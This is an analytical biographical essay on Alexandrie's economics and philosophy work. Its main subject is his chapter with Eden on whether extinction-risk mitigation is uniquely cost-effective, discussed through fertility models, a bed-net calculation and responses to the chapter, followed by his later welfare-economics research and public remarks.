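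Higher wages now have two opposing effects on how many children people have. Parents can afford more children, as in the Malthusian model. But each child also takes time away from work (16% of it, in the version Alexandrie and Eden use), and higher wages make that time more valuable. If this second effect, called the substitution effect, is the stronger one, survivors have fewer children and the loss grows.

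To see which effect is larger, Alexandrie and Eden run the model with standard parameter values. They assume that a generation lasts 25 years, a third of output goes to owners of capital, and technology stays constant. If a shock kills less than about 13% of people, the population partly recovers. After larger shocks, the lasting loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of lasting to initial loss is highest when the shock kills roughly 35% of people.

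The ratio cannot stay high as catastrophes approach extinction, because a catastrophe can at most eliminate all future lives. The ratio for a 35% shock is therefore at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9, and for a 90% shock it is at most about 1.1.

These thresholds deserve little weight because they come from a single set of parameter values, one of which Alexandrie and Eden chose to keep the population constant before the shock. They caution readers to conclude only that some efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes could score above 1.

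### Catastrophes that also destroy capital

The argument is stronger when a catastrophe destroys property as well as lives. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the world's capital. In most economic models, production has constant returns to scale, so half the workers with half the machines produce half the output. Each survivor then has the same capital, wage and wealth as before. Parents in these models respond to their own circumstances, not to the size of the world's population, so they have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population stays 50% below its earlier path, and the ratio is 1.

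This result does not depend on estimates of the income and substitution effects, because a shock to all factors causes neither. But in the Malthusian model, it holds only if the catastrophe also destroys natural resources in the same proportion. A war that killed half the population but spared the farmland would leave twice as much land per survivor, and the population would grow back. Alexandrie and Eden also set aside the possibility that a smaller population invents less.

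The same death toll can thus have different long-run effects. A pandemic leaves factories standing, so the eventual loss may be proportionally smaller or larger than the initial one. An asteroid or a war may destroy people and capital together, which makes the eventual loss more likely to be proportional to the initial one.

### Whether resource limits will return

Few economists think the Malthusian model describes fertility today. Since the industrial revolution, people have learned to get far more out of natural resources, and fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, although the model predicts that it should rise with income. Many high- and middle-income countries now have too few births to replace their populations. Geruso and Spears (2023) urge longtermists to study the risk that humanity ends with "a whimper", as the population shrinks over a few centuries to a few million.

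The argument, however, depends on fertility in the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden give two reasons why resource limits might bind again. First, groups with more children could come to make up most of the population. Second, artificial intelligence could bring long, rapid growth in machine labour and capital until energy or land runs short. Either development would favour recovery and so support the traditional case for giving priority to preventing extinction.

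In a forum discussion of *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, one commenter argued that over hundreds of generations, selection for higher fertility was much better supported than the alternative models. Alexandrie called this a very important point and gave two replies, adding that Eden might not agree with them. The first relies on a finding by Arenberg and colleagues that even high-fertility groups tend towards replacement level or below. A population can therefore shrink even if fertility runs in families and some groups are still growing.

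Alexandrie also replied that humanity may not last long enough for selection to matter. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is only about 0.004%.

This second reply is hard to reconcile with the premise that most lives lie in an immense future. At a constant extinction risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, or roughly a trillion lives at 10 billion per century. Alexandrie and Eden's calculation uses an expected 10²⁴ future lives, a trillion times as many. Almost all of those lives must belong to futures that last much longer or hold many more people, where selection has time to take effect and resources may well run short. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that Malthusian futures could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for their argument,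 and current fertility data cannot resolve it.

### The bed-net calculation

Alexandrie and Eden also respond to the possible objection that no one can buy protection against an all-factor shock. Their example is the reverse of such a shock, adding people and capital in equal proportion. A donor pays for bed nets, which protect people from malaria, and gives each person saved as much capital as the average person has.

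They use the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. World output is around $12,000 per person a year, of which about a third, $4,000, goes to owners of capital. If capital earns 10% a year (5% interest and 5% to cover wear), the average person has $4,000/0.1 = $40,000 of capital. Saving a life and adding that much capital therefore costs $45,000. The money must come from consumption rather than other investments, or it would not add to the world's capital.

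At that price, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. Divided by a population of 8 billion, this is a tiny proportional increase, but in the Barro-Becker model it is permanent. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, the gain is

0.0022 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives,

or 275 billion lives for $100.

The figure of 10²⁴ comes from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They estimate that $100 spent on biosecurity adds 200 million future lives, and that $100 spent on asteroid detection adds 300,000. By this comparison, bed nets with capital do over a thousand times as much good as biosecurity. Greaves and MacAskill had used bed nets as their benchmark for near-term spending.

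The result seems inconsistent with the framework. Preventing extinction and adding people and capital together both have a ratio of 1, so a dollar spent on either should do equal good. The number of future lives cannot explain the gap, since it multiplies both sides. The remaining explanation is the cost of saving a current life.

Alexandrie and Eden do not make this comparison, but the published figures allow a rough one. Adding 200 million lives to an expected 10²⁴ amounts to lowering the probability of extinction by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 0.0000016 of a current life per $100, or one life per $62.5 million. The bed-net package costs $45,000 per life, about 1,400 times less, and this difference accounts for the whole gap.

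So if both estimates are right, policymakers have not allocated money as the framework assumes. But the biosecurity estimate is deliberately cautious. It supposes that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems worldwide would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. Greaves and MacAskill call the spending figure very conservative and point out that such broad spending does not specifically target extinction.

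*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in the same volume as Alexandrie and Eden's, is far more optimistic. Shulman and Thornley judge that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and more likely by 0.5. On the lower figure, this would save 5 million current lives in expectation, at no more than $80,000 each. On the higher figure, the cost per life falls to $16,000, less than that of the bed-net package.

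Not all those catastrophes would end in extinction. If only a tenth did, and only those were counted, the lower figure would imply a cost of about $500,000 per current life. That is still 125 times cheaper than the biosecurity estimate, and the bed-net package would be ahead by a factor of about 11. Shulman and Thornley's risk reductions are judgements rather than measurements, so they cannot establish which option is better, but they do show that the thousandfold advantage depends heavily on one pessimistic estimate.

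Another weakness of the calculation is its number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill build their scenarios by multiplying how long civilisation lasts by its carrying capacity, the largest population its resources can support. But the bed-net calculation works only if population has no such limit, because at carrying capacity an extra person today has no lasting effect on population size.

Alexandrie and Eden use the package to show that some other intervention could have a lasting effect on population, and they do not mean the figure literally. They doubt that the Barro-Becker model will hold forever, since cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They also describe the package as unconventional and perhaps politically impractical.

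Alexandrie and Eden therefore conclude only that extinction risk mitigation may not be *uniquely* cost-effective. It could be as valuable as its advocates claim, and other interventions could still be equally or more cost-effective. They say their argument is strongest if fertility stays low or the background risk of extinction is high, and weaker if resources eventually limit the population. Even then, preventing the permanent loss of those resources could do as much good per dollar as preventing extinction.

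## Doctoral study in Zurich and the response to the chapter, 2024 to 2026

Alexandrie had moved to the University of Zurich by 5 December 2024, when his EconPapers profile listed its Department of Economics as his workplace. PhilPeople still listed him as a doctoral student there in June 2026, although the same entry places him in Oxford, presumably because nobody updated the location after he moved. None of his public profiles gives a thesis topic, supervisor or starting date. His co-author Eden, who arrived in Zurich in the summer of 2024, works in the same department, but this does not establish that she supervises his doctorate.

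Alexandrie describes his interests differently on different sites. His PhilPeople entry still lists his philosophical interests from the Oxford years, along with more specialised ones such as the logic of "if" sentences. On his website, he names welfare economics and public economics, especially income inequality, distributive justice and fairness between generations. On Bluesky, he mentions growth, inequality and catastrophic risks. The newer lists are closer to policy, but the old one is still up, so the differences may reflect the audience as much as a change in his interests.

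One of the Bluesky posts, from November 2024, shows that incomes in poor countries have risen by less than incomes in rich countries in absolute terms, but by more in relative terms. If income per person rises from 1,000 to 2,000 in a poor country and from 40,000 to 60,000 in a rich one, the gap widens from 39,000 to 58,000, but the rich country goes from being 40 times as rich to 30 times as rich. Whether inequality between the two has grown depends on whether one thinks the absolute gap or the ratio matters.

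### Utilitarianism from weaker assumptions

In December 2024, Alexandrie passed on an observation by the philosopher Hilary Greaves that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill said little about why welfare should be summed rather than combined in some other way. *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025), his newest working paper, offers a reason. He released it in May and revised it in August. The paper starts from the common view that a person's lifetime well-being is the integral of their utility at each moment. For example, an hour at level 6 followed by two hours at level 2 adds up to 10. Given that view, Alexandrie proves that the classical utilitarian ranking is the only one that meets a set of anonymity and dominance axioms, which he calls remarkably weak.

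Under a typical anonymity axiom, it doesn't matter which person has which life. Under a typical dominance axiom, an outcome is better if it is better at every position, from worst-off to best-off. These axioms cannot single out utilitarianism if they apply only to lifetime totals. For example, utilitarians prefer lifetime totals of 1 and 9 for two people over totals of 5 and 4, because the sum is 10 rather than 9. Prioritarians who add the square roots of the totals prefer 5 and 4, because that sum is about 4.24 rather than 4. Both views satisfy both axioms. The axioms don't settle this case because the best-off person does better with 1 and 9, while the worst-off person does better with 5 and 4.

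The argument must therefore depend heavily on the assumption about time, and a prioritarian should examine that assumption. An axiom that allowed an hour of good experience to move from one life to another without loss of value would quickly lead to utilitarianism, since only the total could then matter. But a prioritarian who cares about whole lives would reject that axiom.

Alexandrie claims that the theorem's main advantage is that it avoids the chief ethical objections to earlier derivations of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, for instance, requires society to follow expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets a prize would then be no better for society than giving it to Ann, although the toss seems fairer. A derivation that does not rely on lotteries would not face this objection.

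The paper is consistent with *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, in which Alexandrie defended prioritarianism against one counterexample without endorsing it. Two further papers are in progress, and neither has a public draft. One is on a "psychophysical" foundation for discounting. Psychophysics studies how sensations relate to physical stimuli, and the just-noticeable difference is one of its basic concepts, so the project may build on the 2023 impossibility results. The other is on linear and geometric averaging. The linear average of 2 and 8 is 5, and the geometric average, the square root of their product, is 4.

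### From working paper to chapter

Alexandrie and Eden released their working paper on 4 July 2023. Oxford University Press published it on 18 August 2025 as chapter 20 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. In the title, "existential risk" became "extinction risk", and in the text, the "longtermist argument" for preventing extinction became the "long-run argument".

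The new title fits the argument better. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A war that left every later generation at 1% of its expected size would plausibly meet the second condition. Under the old title, one of the chapter's main alternatives to existential risk mitigation was therefore arguably an example of it. The new title's term, extinction, is narrower, which makes the comparison with other catastrophes clear.

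The standards of economics journals may help explain why this work appeared in a book instead. In *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), a forum discussion where contributors introduced their chapters, Shakked Noy summarises a chapter he wrote with his father Ilan, also an economist. They argue that leading economics journals accept empirical work only if it carefully identifies causes, and theory only if it is general and technically demanding. Those standards exclude arguments that are trivial to formalise. The long-term value ratio takes a few lines of algebra, and no experiment could reveal how population would behave over the thousands of years after a catastrophe. The Noys expect individual economists to keep producing such research, but mostly as a side project.

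On 10 September 2025, Alexandrie posted a summary in a thread that Toby Tremlett had opened for people entering an essay competition about the book. In it he considers a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, and writes that its ratio is above 1 if the population recovers and below 1 if the loss grows. His own definition implies the reverse. This is a slip rather than a change of view, because his next sentence, that extinction risk mitigation can be the better option only if the population recovers, follows only from the correct version.

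The summary also makes clear that partial recovery is enough, which is easy to miss because the chapter defines Recovery as a full return to the earlier path. In the framework, preventing extinction does more good per dollar than preventing Parfit's war, which kills 99% of people, as long as later generations reach more than 1% of the size they would otherwise have had. Parfit's own claim, that the last 1% of deaths matters more than the first 99%, requires them to reach more than half that size. Someone who doubts full recovery can therefore still accept both conclusions.

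### Measures that lower several risks at once

Responses to the chapter have come mainly from blogs and forum posts. Alexandrie lists coverage on two blogs, *Reflective Altruism* and *Good Thoughts*. One reader, who discussed a draft with him, raised a problem with the framework. Alexandrie and Eden give each catastrophe its own budget and a probability that falls as that budget rises. But some measures, such as stockpiling masks, make mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. Governments then don't spend a separate amount on each, so the step that yields the long-term value ratio no longer works.

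One natural fix is to apply the framework to measures instead of catastrophes. If governments divide their money well by their own standards, the last dollar spent on each measure saves the same expected number of current lives. The donor's return on a measure is then proportional to a weighted average of the ratios for the catastrophes it helps prevent, where each catastrophe's weight is its share of the current lives the measure saves.

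The figures below are invented. They show two mixed programmes between two pure cases, first where smaller disasters have a ratio of 0.4 (partial recovery) and then where they have a ratio of 1.5 (the loss grows).

| Programme | Share of saved current lives due to preventing extinction | Average if smaller disasters score 0.4 | Average if smaller disasters score 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents only extinction | 100% | 1 | 1 |
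| Aimed at extinction | 30% | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| General preparedness | 10% | 0.46 | 1.45 |
| Prevents only smaller disasters | 0% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

With partial recovery, preventing only extinction is 2.5 times as good per dollar as preventing only smaller disasters. Between the two mixed programmes, the advantage shrinks to about a quarter. If losses grow, general preparedness is better, but again by less than in the pure cases.

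The objection supports giving extinction unique priority only if programmes against extinction and programmes against ordinary pandemics prevent systematically different mixes of disasters, and the reader who raised it offers no evidence that they do. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of the Barro-Becker model, shocks that kill less than about 13% of people have a ratio below 1. Mild disasters are probably much more common than severe ones, so a programme against ordinary pandemics might score below 1 overall. But money meant for preventing extinction also prevents mild disasters, and these lower its average too.

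The highest ratio in the calibration, just under 2.4 for a shock that kills about 35% of people, is also a poor guide to giving, because a donor cannot buy protection against only the pandemics that kill 35%. Alexandrie and Eden's result for shocks that destroy people and capital in equal proportion is a safer guide. Those shocks have a ratio of 1 at every size, so any mix of them also averages 1.

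The same reader questioned a side remark in the chapter, that earlier work generally found preventing extinction far more cost-effective than speeding up space settlement. One source for the remark, a 2003 article by Bostrom, assumes rather than estimates how much a given effort would achieve toward either goal. Toby Ord's chapter in the same book gives another reason to doubt the remark. Ord explains in Tremlett's thread that merely reaching each milestone a year earlier adds an amount of value that does not grow with the length of humanity's future, so it rarely competes with reducing existential risk, whereas the value of a lasting proportional improvement does grow with that length.

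Faster settlement could be an improvement of that second kind if the final population depends on resources. Avoiding a year's delay would then be as valuable as lowering the risk of extinction by two in ten billion, the share of the reachable universe lost with each year of delay. Even with so small a figure, the comparison depends on what each would cost, and neither cost is known.

### Collapse without recovery

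*Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum essay, extends the chapter's argument further than Alexandrie and Eden do. It also draws on Geruso and Spears's chapter on depopulation, in which they argue that technological progress depends on the number of people. On this view, population, science and industry might never return to their earlier levels after a large enough catastrophe. If such a collapse prevented 99.9% of future lives, it would be almost as bad as extinction. The essay adds that collapse is probably more likely than extinction, so preventing it may matter more.

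The framework supports the first step more clearly than the second. If a catastrophe kills 99% of people and prevents 99.9% of future lives, its ratio is about 1.01, nearly the same as extinction's. But the ratio does not include the likelihood of a catastrophe, because the framework assumes that governments have already divided their money well. Someone who thinks governments neglect collapse has a better reason to give it priority.

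The essay also discusses how survivors might rebuild, which is outside the chapter's framework of prevention. Industrial society has used up much of the fossil fuel that was easy to reach, and the essay leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal. It proposes archives of scientific knowledge that people with little technology could find and understand centuries later. Engineers have worked on storing data for very long periods, but few people have studied how to make it intelligible to a culture with a different language. Such measures would add little if population and industry recovered on their own, so doubts about Recovery strengthen the case for them.

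The additional damage from slower innovation is less certain. In November 2024, Alexandrie recommended a working paper by Kevin Kuruc, who argues that a larger population may invent things in fewer calendar years but plausibly not in fewer *person-years*, the total number of years people have lived. Suppose 10 billion people would find a cure in 10 years, and 5 billion would need 20. Either way, people live 100 billion person-years without it. If humanity has a fixed number of person-years ahead of it, the smaller population loses nothing by inventing more slowly. But if humanity ends on a fixed date, the smaller population has fewer lives in total and spends just as many person-years waiting for the cure, so a larger share of its lives go without it. Kuruc's argument weakens the case for counting slower progress as an extra loss, but the loss of people remains.

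### Other public comments

In a forum poll on whether morality is objective, Alexandrie put the probability at somewhat less than 50%. Some moral judgements, such as that pain is bad, seem objectively true to him, and he finds the argument from moral disagreement against objective morality very weak. He gives more weight to doubts about how people could know moral facts, and to the possibility that evolution shaped moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true.

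When someone questioned the example of pain, he defined it as a sensation that a person dislikes while having it. On this definition, whether an experience is painful depends on the person, but whether undeserved pain is bad need not depend on anyone's attitude to it. He argued that undeserved pain seeming bad is some evidence that it is bad, much as there seeming to be a physical world is evidence that there is one.

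He has also long found it plausible that there are objective facts about what is good but none about what people ought to do. His solo papers on welfare would be compatible with that view, since in them he ranks outcomes as better or worse without deriving duties from the ranking.

Alexandrie's interests include the economics and philosophy of artificial intelligence, but none of his papers is about AI alignment or governance, and he does not take a position on either in his research posts. His most direct remark about AI progress is a joke from January 2025, when he posted a page of his handwritten notes beside the version that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had typeset correctly on the first attempt, and called it evidence of the singularity, or runaway technological progress.
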